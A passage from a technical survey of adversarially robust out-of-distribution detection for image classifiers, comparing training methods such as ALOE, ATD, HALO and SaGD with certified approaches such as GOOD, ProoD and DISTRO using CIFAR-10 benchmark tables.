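For an ID image x, PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on the correct label y. For an outlier x′, it searches for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from the uniform distribution U. The optimiser then trains the network to give the correct label for the perturbed x and a uniform output for the perturbed x′. Chen, Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, the 2020 method RATIO has the same objective but limits the perturbation's l2 norm.

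Perturbing the ID image to raise the loss doesn't always lower its detection score. A confident wrong label gives both a high loss and a high MSP, so some of the training perturbations wouldn't fool the detector.

Chen, Li and colleagues compared ALOE with simpler versions of the same training. The table gives AUROCs in percent for MSP on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets, under a two-sided attack with a budget of only 1/255.

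| Training | No attack | Two-sided attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked ID images and outliers | 98.54 | 25.13 |
| Attacked ID images, no outliers | 87.23 | 66.73 |
| Attacked ID images, unattacked outliers (AOE) | 97.76 | 78.39 |
| Attacked ID images and outliers (ALOE) | 98.34 | 91.26 |

Attacking the outliers as well as the ID images during training improves detection under attack by 13 points here, without reducing it on unaltered images. Using ODIN instead of MSP on the ALOE network adds another 1.4 points under attack.

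With larger budgets, ALOE's AUROC falls to 83.26% at 2/255 and 73.46% at 3/255, then rises slightly to 75.52% at 4/255. A fixed detector can't do better against an optimal attack when the budget grows, so the rise probably comes from retraining. The number of PGD steps in ALOE's training depends on the budget, and Chen, Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

### What attacking the outliers adds at 8/255

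Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested three of these versions at 8/255 and reported results for each attack direction separately. Their AUROCs are again for MSP on CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Training | No attack | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked ID images, no outliers | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| AOE | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
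| ALOE | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |

AOE resembles the toy network trained on attacked ID points and unattacked outliers, which remained vulnerable to attacks that raise outlier scores. On real images, adding unattacked outliers to ID-only adversarial training improved AUROC by about eight points under either attack. This is evidence against the idea that unattacked outliers remove the protection ID-only training gives against score-raising attacks.

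The change from AOE to ALOE is harder to explain. Attacking the outliers in training should help most against attacks that raise OOD scores, but it added only one point there, compared with 12 points against attacks that lower ID scores. A partial explanation is that, as Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, attacked outliers teach the network to be uncertain over a larger region around each outlier. Unaltered OOD images would then score lower, so an attack would have to lower an ID image's score further to bring it below theirs. That fits the six-point gain without an attack, but it doesn't explain why the gain is so small when the OOD images are attacked. The comparison also uses only one score and a ten-step attack.

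### OSAD

Open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) trains without outliers. It adds denoising layers to the network and combines the usual adversarial training loss with a loss for reconstructing the clean image from the attacked one and a loss from a self-supervised task that uses transformed copies of the image. The aim is to learn features that depend on the image's content, so that OOD images stand out even under attack. OSAD uses OpenMax for detection.

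OSAD is trained with attacks on ID images only, so any protection against attacks that raise OOD scores has to transfer from that training. Its developers tested it with attacks on the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector instead, OSAD with OpenMax had an AUROC of 54.4% when ID scores were lowered, 55.4% when OOD scores were raised, and 25.1% when both were done.

### ATD

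The adversarially trained discriminator (ATD) of Azizmalayeri and colleagues leaves classification to a finished network and trains a separate small network to tell ID from OOD. It has three parts:

- A feature extractor f, which is an adversarially trained classifier without its last layer. Its weights stay fixed.
- A generator G, which turns random noise z into artificial feature vectors.
- A discriminator D, which gives a feature vector a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means ID.

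The discriminator tries to maximise

E[min log D(f(x + δ))] + α · E[min log(1 − D(f(x′ + δ)))] + (1 − α) · E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The attack lowers the score of each ID image x and raises the score of each real outlier x′. The generator is trained against the discriminator to minimise the last term by producing features that the discriminator classifies as ID. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set α to 0.5, used food images from Food-101 as real outliers, and used SVHN to choose the best discriminator during training.

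ATD does not attack the generated features during training, for two reasons. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so its output is already adversarial. That output also changes constantly during training, and in the paper's two-dimensional example, attacking changing outputs gave no robustness on the OOD side. In a version of ATD that works on images instead of features, attacking the generated images required extra computation and slightly reduced the two-sided AUROC, from 56.0% to 54.6%.

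Working on features instead of images matters more. A generator that only has to produce a short feature vector has an easier task than one that produces an image, so it can cover a wider range of OOD inputs. The full ATD reaches 69.3% under the two-sided attack, 13 points more than the image version.

However, most of the robustness comes from the feature extractor. Replacing it with an ordinarily trained one cut the two-sided AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9%. With the robust extractor and a discriminator trained without attacks, the two-sided AUROC was still 51.1%. The AUROC was 74.1% when only ID scores were lowered and 72.0% when only OOD scores were raised. Training the discriminator against attacks on both sides improved these one-sided figures to 83.7% and 86.2%.

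### HALO's loss

Lyons Keenan and colleagues built HALO by applying the TRADES idea to outliers as well as ID images. The loss for an ID image x with label y is

L_ID = CE(f(x), y) + β₁ · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · CE(f(x̃), ỹ)

and the loss for an outlier x′ is

L_OE = KL(f(x′), U) + β₂ · max KL(f(x′), f(x′ + δ))

The full loss is the average L_ID plus η times the average L_OE. The default weights are η = 2, γ = 0.5 and β₁ = β₂ = 3. The outliers come from TIN-597, and the training attack takes ten PGD steps at 8/255.

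ALOE trains only on attacked images. HALO, like TRADES, has separate terms for the unaltered image and for the attack, so a developer can adjust the balance between them.

Both divergence terms use the same attack, which searches for the largest change in the output in any direction, but it comes to move the score in opposite directions on the two kinds of image. During training, the output for an unaltered outlier approaches the uniform distribution, where MSP is at its minimum, so any change raises the score. With three classes, a change from one third each to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 has a divergence of 0.31 and, with the default weights, adds about 1.9 to the loss.

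The output for an unaltered ID image is close to certain, so most changes to it lower the score. But an attack that swaps the probabilities 0.976 and 0.018 between two classes leaves MSP, entropy and GEN unchanged, even though the divergence between the original and altered outputs is about 3.8. HALO therefore also penalises changes that wouldn't fool the detector. This helps the classifier, because such a swap changes the predicted label.

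The term with weight γ comes from helper-based adversarial training (HAT), a variant of TRADES by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, which also supplied ATD's feature extractor. It works in three steps:

1. Take the perturbation δ that PGD found for the image and double it, which gives x̃ = x + 2δ.
2. Let an ordinarily trained classifier label x + δ, and call its answer ỹ.
3. Train the robust network to give x̃ the label ỹ.

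TRADES tends to make a network insensitive to perturbations well beyond the budget, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If δ changes an image of a horse enough that the ordinary classifier labels it a deer, the helper term trains the network to output "deer" at twice that distance. The network's output then has to stay constant within the budget but not far outside it.

An ablation shows how much each part contributes. The table gives averages over three training runs on CIFAR-10. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the weights so that the first four networks had nearly the same classification accuracy under attack.

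| Training | No attack | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 71.94 | 57.61 | 60.76 | 46.26 |
| HAT | 76.34 | 58.17 | 62.58 | 43.73 |
| HALO without the helper term | 90.21 | 75.73 | 77.88 | 58.83 |
| HALO | 92.04 | 77.62 | 80.17 | 60.41 |
| HALO with a helper term for outliers too | 90.89 | 70.50 | 76.43 | 51.13 |

The outliers account for most of the improvement. Adding L_OE to TRADES raises AUROC by about 18 points without an attack and about 18 and 17 under the two one-sided attacks. The helper term adds only about two more points, roughly the size of the variation between runs without it. The ablation doesn't separate the benefit of training on outliers from the benefit of attacking them.

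Adding a second helper term for the outliers makes the detector worse. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that ID test images closely resemble the training images, whereas OOD test images may look quite different from the training outliers. A network that is uncertain in a large region around each training outlier is therefore more likely to be uncertain about new kinds of OOD image, and the second helper term shrinks that region.

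### Results on CIFAR-10

Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained the earlier methods and tested all of them with 40 PGD steps at 8/255. Each cell lists the AUROC in percent with no attack, with ID scores lowered, with OOD scores raised, and with both attacks. The last row is the average over all six OOD sets, including the three not shown.

| OOD set | ALOE | OSAD | ATD | HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
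| CIFAR-100 | 73.78 / 50.80 / 53.70 / 31.93 | 74.54 / 51.77 / 54.86 / 33.23 | 80.11 / 53.64 / 60.49 / 34.95 | 83.44 / 66.86 / 67.51 / 48.85 |
| SVHN | 79.84 / 54.88 / 59.07 / 35.06 | 86.49 / 63.56 / 69.69 / 45.01 | 86.59 / 58.63 / 66.65 / 37.57 | 94.59 / 80.94 / 82.33 / 61.92 |
| MNIST | 70.76 / 46.57 / 65.13 / 41.36 | 68.16 / 49.68 / 60.63 / 40.90 | 99.57 / 96.63 / 99.37 / 95.46 | 92.33 / 82.36 / 89.02 / 77.10 |
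| Average | 76.50 / 53.08 / 59.02 / 35.94 | 79.07 / 57.17 / 62.24 / 39.60 | 87.98 / 66.11 / 72.30 / 48.91 | 91.13 / 77.78 / 79.60 / 61.82 |

On average, HALO has a gap of less than two points and a floor of almost 78%, so it meets the definition of symmetric robustness at a budget where ROSS is close to chance. It is less reliable on similar images. Against CIFAR-100, the floor is 66.86%, and the two-sided attack reduces HALO to 48.85%, slightly below chance.

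ALOE's results show that training against attacks in both directions isn't enough. TRADES, which is trained without outliers, does better on average than ALOE under all three attacks, and ALOE does better only on unaltered images.

ATD beats HALO only on MNIST, but by a wide margin. Lyons Keenan and colleagues think ATD's unstable training, in which the generator and discriminator compete, produced a detector that overfits to this simple dataset. ATD can't literally overfit to MNIST, since it doesn't train on it. ATD does use SVHN, another set of digits, to select the discriminator, but that isn't a convincing explanation either, because ATD does far worse on SVHN itself. MNIST raises ATD's averages considerably. Over the other five sets, ATD averages 60.01% with ID scores lowered and 66.88% with OOD scores raised, compared with 76.86% and 77.71% for HALO.

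ATD did much better in its own paper, with 83.7% and 86.2%. The OOD sets were different, and the feature extractor had trained on extra images. These came from 80 Million Tiny Images and carried labels assigned by another classifier. Lyons Keenan and colleagues withheld the extra images from ATD in the main comparison because the other methods didn't have them. They then gave 500,000 such images to both ATD and HALO and trained for longer:

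| Average over six OOD sets | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATD with extra images | 75.13 | 79.75 | 59.11 |
| HALO with extra images | 79.97 | 80.08 | 60.81 |

The extra images helped ATD far more than HALO, and almost eliminated HALO's average lead under the score-raising attack. Under that attack, ATD beat HALO on Places365 and MNIST and matched it on Tiny ImageNet. HALO's advantage in the main comparison therefore depends partly on how much ID data is available.

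### Separate weights for the two directions

Raising β₁ makes the network's output more stable on ID images, and raising β₂ makes it more stable on outliers. A developer could therefore increase β₁ if false rejections are the greater concern, or β₂ if false acceptances are. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tried a range of combinations. The table gives the best one for each direction, with results averaged over the six OOD sets and three training runs.

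| Weights | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ = 3, β₂ = 3 (default) | 77.58 | 80.14 |
| β₁ = 3, β₂ = 2 | 77.99 | 80.42 |
| β₁ = 2, β₂ = 5 | 77.60 | 80.73 |

Tuning gains 0.41 points in one direction and 0.59 in the other. The standard deviation between runs of the default HALO in the ablation was 0.19 and 0.27 points. Picking the best of many combinations also favours those that scored well by chance. The gain against the score-lowering attack comes almost entirely from SVHN and MNIST, and on CIFAR-100 the tuned network does slightly worse than the default.

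Both tuned networks match or beat the default under both attacks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had warned that robustness in the two directions might conflict, because attacking only the outliers in their two-dimensional example pulled the detection boundary closer to the ID points. HALO's results show little sign of this conflict within the range its developers found useful.

More extreme ratios reduce AUROC under both attacks, including the one that the larger weight should defend against. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that training then reduces the dominant term at the expense of the others. For example, a network that gives every image the same output has zero divergence under any attack, but it can't separate ID from OOD images. The larger the weight on one divergence term, the more separation between clean ID and OOD images the optimiser will sacrifice to reduce it. Even if an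 attack can't move an ID image's score, that image is still hard to distinguish from an OOD image that started at nearly the same score.

Increasing both weights together has a similar effect. With β = 6 instead of 3, HALO did better under the two-sided attack but worse under either one-sided attack, and its AUROC on unaltered images was lower. The two-sided attack shrinks the difference between scores from both sides, so the stability of the scores matters more relative to the difference on unaltered images.

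### Did the attack on HALO work?

HALO adds no randomness and no gradient steps at test time, so PGD can follow the gradient through the network that the detector uses. Lyons Keenan and colleagues still checked whether their attack was too weak. They varied the number of steps and adjusted the step size to match:

| PGD steps | ID scores lowered | OOD scores raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.35 | 80.15 | 63.06 |
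| 10 | 77.96 | 79.78 | 62.23 |
| 40 | 77.78 | 79.59 | 61.81 |
| 120 | 77.75 | 79.56 | 61.75 |

Increasing PGD from 40 to 120 steps lowers AUROC by at most 0.06 points, so the standard attack had practically converged. But PGD can also converge quickly to a poor solution if the gradients are misleading, so HALO was also tested against two attacks that don't use its gradient. One transfers perturbations made for ATD, and the other is the gradient-free Square attack, adapted to target entropy and run for 1,000 iterations. HALO used MSP in the PGD and transfer tests.

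| Attack | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on HALO | 65.97 / 67.93 / 45.48 | 78.57 / 81.66 / 57.52 |
| Transfer from ATD | 78.28 / 78.34 / 69.15 | 90.61 / 90.40 / 83.52 |
| Square attack | 77.41 / 78.39 / 68.56 | 88.91 / 89.70 / 80.80 |

The cells give the AUROC with ID scores lowered, with OOD scores raised, and with both. PGD reduces the AUROC most in every test, by 8 to 12 points in the one-sided tests, as one would expect if HALO's gradients are informative.

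A remaining weakness is that the attack targets entropy, while HALO's main results use GEN. The two scores usually change together, but an attack on GEN itself might find perturbations that this one misses.

The mismatch is probably not large. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared scores on the same HALO network, GEN led MSP by 1.3 points without an attack and by 1.4 both when ID scores were lowered and when OOD scores were raised. If the attack were much less effective against GEN than against MSP, GEN's lead should have grown more under attack. The energy score had the same AUROCs as GEN in all three cases, but that result deserves less trust because spreading the probabilities evenly doesn't necessarily lower energy. Running PGD directly on the GEN score would settle the matter and take little compute.

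### RODEO: outliers made to order

Every method above that uses real outliers depends on how well those outliers represent the OOD test images. *RODEO* (2025) proposes generating outliers close to the ID classes for adversarial training instead of collecting them. It first finds words related in meaning to the class labels, perhaps "tractor" for the class "truck". A generator then combines these words with the ID training images to produce images that resemble the training set but belong to none of its classes.

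The method needs no hand-picked outlier set, but it still relies on outside data, since Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it as using pretrained image-text models to supplement the outliers. *RODEO* claims improvements of up to 50% in AUROC over earlier methods under attack, and competitive results without an attack. The 50% figure is a maximum over several related tasks, including novelty detection and open-set recognition, so it is weak evidence of how much the method improves results on CIFAR-10 or against either attack direction.

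HALO's AUROCs under attack are lowest against CIFAR-100, whose images are close in style to CIFAR-10. Outliers nearer to the ID classes might still help most there.

### Sharpness-aware geometric defence

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use no outliers at all. Their method, SaGD, perturbs ID images in training and changes both the features and the optimiser:

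- The training attack is Jitter, which pushes the softmax output away from the correct label after rescaling the logits and adding noise.
- The network places each image on two curved surfaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. The losses pull images of the same class together and keep different classes apart.
- Before each update, the optimiser moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, which should make adversarial training converge better.

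The detector compares an image's features with those of the training images. Its score is minus the distance to the k-th nearest one.

Li and colleagues attacked both ID and OOD images at 8/255 with ten steps. On CIFAR-10, SaGD's AUROC was 95.77% without an attack, 94.70% under PGD and 93.01% under AutoAttack. The AUROCs under attack are more than 30 points above HALO's under a two-sided attack, and SaGD uses no outliers. However, the attacks come from a standard toolbox and target the classifier's loss, not the distance to the nearest neighbours, so these results may overstate SaGD's robustness.

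Several results suggest that the attacks hardly threaten the detector. A single-step attack lowered the AUROC to 92.99%, doing more damage than ten-step PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack did no damage, leaving the AUROC at 95.80%. Increasing an adaptive version of PGD from 100 to 1,000 steps raised the AUROC from 94.18% to 94.50%.

The clearest sign that these attacks did not target the detector is that they improved detection for a variant of SaGD trained on PGD perturbations instead of Jitter. Its AUROC rose from 60.31% on unaltered images to 75.42% under PGD and 95.19% under the single-step attack. SaGD may still be robust, but testing this would require running PGD against the nearest-neighbour score, lowering the scores of ID images and raising those of OOD images.

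In the same ablation, SaGD depended much more on Jitter training than on the sharpness-aware optimiser. Averaged over the clean test and five attacks, AUROC was 94.83% for the full method, 94.48% without the optimiser and 80.37% without Jitter training. The optimiser added very little to AUROC, but it reduced average FPR95 from 32.35% to 27.68%.

### HALO and ROSS at the same budget

HALO and ROSS have the best evidence of a small gap on CIFAR-10. Their evaluations use the same six OOD sets, with ResNet-18 networks, 40 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows HALO's averages over three runs and the results for the best version of ROSS, which uses fDBD as its base score.

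| | HALO | ROSS-fDBD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.04 | 86.64 |
| ID scores lowered | 77.62 | 59.10 |
| OOD scores raised | 80.17 | 58.81 |
| Training outliers | TIN-597 | None |
| Classifier | Adversarially trained | Standard |
| Attack | Follows the entropy of the network's output | Follows the base score, without the noise |

HALO scores 19 and 21 points higher than ROSS under the two attacks, though ROSS has the smaller gap between its two scores, 0.29 points against 2.55. Each detector's lower score matters much more than the gap here, because HALO's detector still separates most attacked images, while ROSS's isn't much better than guessing.

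The outliers explain most of HALO's lead. TRADES and HAT, which train without them, do about as well as ROSS under attack and much worse on unaltered images. Some of HALO's benefit may also be specific to the benchmark, since TIN-597 resembles the Tiny ImageNet test images. But HALO also leads on other test sets, and it scores above 80% under both attacks on SVHN, Textures and MNIST, none of which looks much like TIN-597.

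Training HALO takes a modest amount of time, about 75 minutes on an H100 graphics processor, but the resulting classifier labels only 84.22% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.08% for the standard network of Chen, Li and colleagues. Adding ROSS to a finished classifier preserves its accuracy, as long as the predicted label still comes from the image without noise.

HALO and ROSS were tested with different attacks, and the difference probably favours ROSS. The attack on HALO uses a slightly mismatched loss but includes everything the detector computes before the final score, whereas the attack on ROSS covers only the base score. A stronger attack is therefore more likely to lower ROSS's figures than HALO's.

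## Guarantees that hold within a perturbation budget

HALO kept most of its AUROC on CIFAR-10 under every attack its developers tried, but a better attack might still break it. A certificate removes this doubt by giving a proven limit on the score over every allowed perturbation. The useful limit is an upper one for OOD images, whose scores attackers try to raise, and a lower one for ID images, whose scores they try to lower.

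A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proven guarantee, as ATOM shows. Its developers reported an average AUROC of 88.94% on CIFAR-10 under attacks that raised the scores of OOD inputs with a budget of 8/255. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked the published model with a wider range of methods and a budget of only 0.01, or 2.55/255. Its AUROC fell to 14.4% with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and 8.6% with SVHN.

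### Guaranteed AUROC

Let U(z) be a proven upper limit on the score of an OOD image z within the budget. The guaranteed AUROC is

P(S(x) > U(z))

for a random ID image x and a random OOD image z. Only the OOD side is at its worst here, because the formula uses the unaltered ID image.

Suppose an OOD image scores 0.3, the best known attack raises its score to 0.5, and a certificate proves that no attack within the budget can raise it above 0.6. An ID image that scores 0.7 will always rank above the OOD image, while one that scores 0.4 can rank below it. Whether an attack can push the OOD image above an ID image that scores 0.55 is unknown. The true AUROC under the best possible score-raising attack therefore lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the AUROC under a real attack. Detectors without a certificate get a guaranteed AUROC of 0 because nobody has proved a limit on their scores under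 attack, so their true AUROC may be higher.

### GOOD: intervals instead of images

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute U with interval bound propagation. This method passes a range for each pixel value through the network instead of a single number. If a layer has weights W and offsets b, and its inputs lie between l and u, its outputs before the activation function lie between

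lower = max(W, 0) · l + min(W, 0) · u + b

upper = max(W, 0) · u + min(W, 0) · l + b

For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1, inputs 0.5 and 0.3, and a budget of 0.1, the first input can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4. The output is then at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The bounds for the next layer use this range as input.

Interval arithmetic gives valid ranges, but they are often too wide because it treats a layer's inputs as independent. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width grows from layer to layer, so the bounds are useless for most ordinary networks, and developers have to train a network to keep them narrow.

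GOOD, the training method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, does this for outliers. Let dₖₗ be the upper limit on the difference between logits k and l, with dₖₖ = 0. Then

MSP ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−dₖₗ)

With ten classes, the limit on MSP is 0.23 if all the other dₖₗ are 1, and 0.69 if they are 3. For one chimpanzee photograph from CIFAR-100, GOOD guarantees that the confidence stays below 22.7% under any perturbation of up to 0.01.

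The training loss is

L = E[CE(f(x), y)] + κ · E[log(M² / 2 + 1)]

where M is the largest dₖₗ for an outlier. The logarithm stops the very large limits early in training from swamping the classification loss. The budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, or about 77, 7.7 and 2.6 steps out of 255.

With SVHN as the ID set, GOOD reached a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97.3% on all four OOD sets in the main comparison, and its classifier was 96.3% accurate. CIFAR-10 was much harder. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images and still included some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence around every outlier also lowered confidence on ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case loss only to the outliers in each batch for which that loss was lowest. The table shows the effect, in percent, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

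| Outliers with worst-case loss | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, OOD scores raised | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| 80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| 100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The stronger guarantee comes with worse detection on unaltered images, and even the best guarantee is only slightly above chance. Accuracy is nearly the same in every row of the table, but it is about five points below that of an ordinary ResNet-18 because interval bounds require a shallower network.

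### ProoD: a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids this loss of accuracy by certifying a separate, small network. This discriminator outputs d(x), an estimate of the probability that x is ID. The system combines it with the class probabilities qₖ(x) of an ordinary classifier:

pₖ(x) = d(x) · qₖ(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

The detection score is the largest pₖ. Since qₖ can't exceed 1,

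S(x) ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · d(x)

If interval bounds prove that d stays below 0.2 for every allowed perturbation of an OOD image, then with ten classes the score of each perturbed image stays below 0.28, no matter how confident an attacker makes the classifier.

The discriminator computes d = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) from a single logit g, and its training loss is

E[log(1 + exp(−g(x)))] + E[log(1 + exp(ḡ(x′)))]

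Here ḡ(x′) is the upper bound on g within a budget of 0.01 around the outlier x′. The ID images x are not perturbed. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output.

The discriminator alone gives many ID images low scores, so the method adds a constant Δ to g. For CIFAR-10, Δ = 3 multiplies the odds of "ID" by about 20. This raises a limit of 0.2 on d to 0.83, and the corresponding limit on the score from 0.28 to 0.85. Adding Δ therefore improves detection on unaltered images but weakens the guarantee.

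The next table gives AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-10 with no attack and under an attack that raises OOD scores within a perturbation budget of 0.01, along with the AUROC guaranteed at that budget. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD for this comparison, applying the worst-case loss to 80% of the outliers.

| OOD set | Outlier exposure | GOOD | ProoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 / 0.9 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 |
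| SVHN | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |
| LSUN classrooms | 100.0 / 2.7 / 0.0 | 97.4 / 93.6 / 70.6 | 100.0 / 59.7 / 58.3 |
| Smooth noise | 99.9 / 1.5 / 0.0 | 96.2 / 89.9 / 72.9 | 99.9 / 38.8 / 38.2 |
| Classification accuracy | 94.91 | 87.39 | 94.99 |

ProoD matches outlier exposure in accuracy and nearly matches it in clean detection. Its AUROC under attack and its guaranteed AUROC differ by at most 1.4 points, so the true worst case, which lies between them, is known almost exactly. That worst case is close to chance, and it falls further at the larger budget of 8/255, where the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 is 39.2%. GOOD has a higher AUROC under attack on all four sets, but on SVHN its guaranteed AUROC is 33 points below its AUROC under attack, and the true worst case could lie anywhere in that range.

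ProoD's guarantee is of no practical use at a fixed threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the attacks got at least 98.7% of OOD images accepted on every set in the table, so loose bounds don't explain the failure. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a useful guarantee for FPR95.

Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become certain far from the training data, a problem that ProoD solves. The last layer of its discriminator has only negative weights, and the features it receives are never negative. As an input grows along a ray, at least one feature normally grows without limit, which drives g towards minus infinity and every class probability towards 1/K.

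### What a score-lowering attack can still do

GOOD and ProoD bound only how far an attack can raise a score. Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks on ID images, arguing that some perturbed ID images should count as OOD and that robustness on ID images would reduce accuracy.

ProoD's formula makes attacks that lower scores harder to defend against than attacks that raise them. A low d is enough to keep an OOD input's score low, but an ID input's score stays high only if both d and the classifier's confidence stay high. With d = 0.9 and a top class probability of 0.99, the score is 0.90. An attacker can cut it to 0.28 by reducing the classifier's probability to 0.3, or to 0.19 by reducing d to 0.1.

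Attacks on the classifier show that small perturbations can lower the scores of many ID images. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, ran AutoAttack on a published ProoD model for CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 95.46% to 2.69% at 2/255. The attack thus changed the predicted class of about 93% of ID images. The straight line between each of these images and its attacked version lies within the budget and contains a point where two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed 0.5. Each image therefore has an allowed perturbation that lowers its score to 0.5 or less, and an attack on the score itself might lower it much further. The same argument covers about 78% of ID images for GOOD, whose accuracy fell from 90.13% to 11.65%.

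Interval bounds also give lower limits, so developers could in principle certify the scores of ID inputs too. But they would have to certify the classifier as well as the discriminator, which lowers accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier with certified labels at 2/255 that was only 71.2% accurate. Meinke and colleagues combined ProoD's discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier. Detection improved in nearly every test, with and without attacks on OOD images, but they didn't test attacks that lower ID scores.

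### DISTRO: which numbers are proofs

DISTRO, the method of Franco and colleagues, adds a denoiser to ProoD. DISTRO adds random noise to the image, removes it with one step of a diffusion model, and passes the result to ProoD's classifier. ProoD's discriminator still receives the original image. The table separates what Franco and colleagues prove from what they measure on CIFAR-10.

| | Lowering ID scores | Raising OOD scores |
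|---|---|---|
| Proven | The predicted class within some l2 distance | An upper limit on the score at an l-infinity budget of 0.01 |
| Measured | Accuracy under AutoAttack (73.34% at 2/255, 27.14% at 8/255) | AUROC under attack (83.24% at 0.01) |

Neither entry in the middle column tests the detection score. The proof about the class implies a weak lower limit, because the class keeps more than half of the probability after averaging over noise. But Franco and colleagues count every image with a certified distance above zero, however small.

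In the raising direction, DISTRO's l-infinity guarantee comes entirely from ProoD's discriminator. The guaranteed AUROC, averaged over the OOD sets, is 59.53% for DISTRO and 59.56% for ProoD. The denoiser improves only the AUROC measured under attack, which was 64.22% for ProoD. Some of this improvement may come from weaker attacks, since the denoiser's random noise disturbs the gradient, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge for attacks on accuracy. When they retrained the methods with the same architecture and outlier set, DISTRO's lead under attack shrank from 19 points to 7. The retrained comparison contains at least one error, because it lists a guaranteed AUROC of 97.63% for ATOM but an AUROC under attack of 62.79%, and a guaranteed AUROC can't exceed the AUROC under attack.

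Franco and colleagues also report an l2 "guaranteed" AUROC of 88.97% for DISTRO, compared with 52.36% for ProoD. This number is not a guarantee in the sense defined above. For an image whose smoothed confidence p exceeds 1/2, they use the upper limit

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

They apply it to both ID and OOD images, although a worst-case test of the ID images would need a lower limit. If p is 1/2 or less, they have no proof and set the score to 0, the most favourable value possible for an OOD image. Because the formula increases with p and AUROC doesn't change under an increasing function, the result is just the AUROC of the smoothed confidence without an attack, with all values up to 1/2 tied.

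Their proof could support a certificate against both attacks that lower the score and attacks that raise it. It shows that a perturbation of l2 size r changes each smoothed class probability by at most √(2/π) · r / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.12 and r = 0.05, the smoothed confidence can rise or fall by at most 0.33. Like the median-smoothing guarantee for Stoica and colleagues' ROSS, this covers only small budgets.

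### Scores that can't move faster than the image

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the limit into the network. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The network's orthogonal weight matrices preserve distances, and its activation function only sorts its inputs, so its output can't change by more than its input does. It learns the signed distance to the edge of the training data, positive inside and negative outside, and this distance is the detection score. Training uses a single class of images and outliers that the method generates near the network's current estimate of that edge.

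A perturbation of size ε can raise or lower any score by at most ε. The guaranteed AUROC is therefore P(D > ε) under either one-sided attack, where D is the unattacked ID score minus the unattacked OOD score. Under a two-sided attack it is

P(D > 2ε)

Béthune and colleagues report this stricter version, which assumes worst-case perturbations of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Their printed formula has the wrong sign before 2ε, which would make AUROC rise with the perturbation budget, but the values they report correctly fall as the budget grows.

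Suppose an ID image scores 0.50, an OOD image scores 0.10, and a perturbation of size ε can change a score by at most ε. With ε = 72/255, or about 0.28, an attack on the ID image can lower its score to no less than 0.22, which is still above 0.10. An attack on the OOD image can raise its score to no more than 0.38, which is still below 0.50. Neither attack alone can reverse the order, but both together could, since the ID score may fall to 0.22 while the OOD score rises to 0.38. With ε = 36/255, or about 0.14, the ID score stays at or above 0.36 and the OOD score at or below 0.24, so the order holds even under both attacks.

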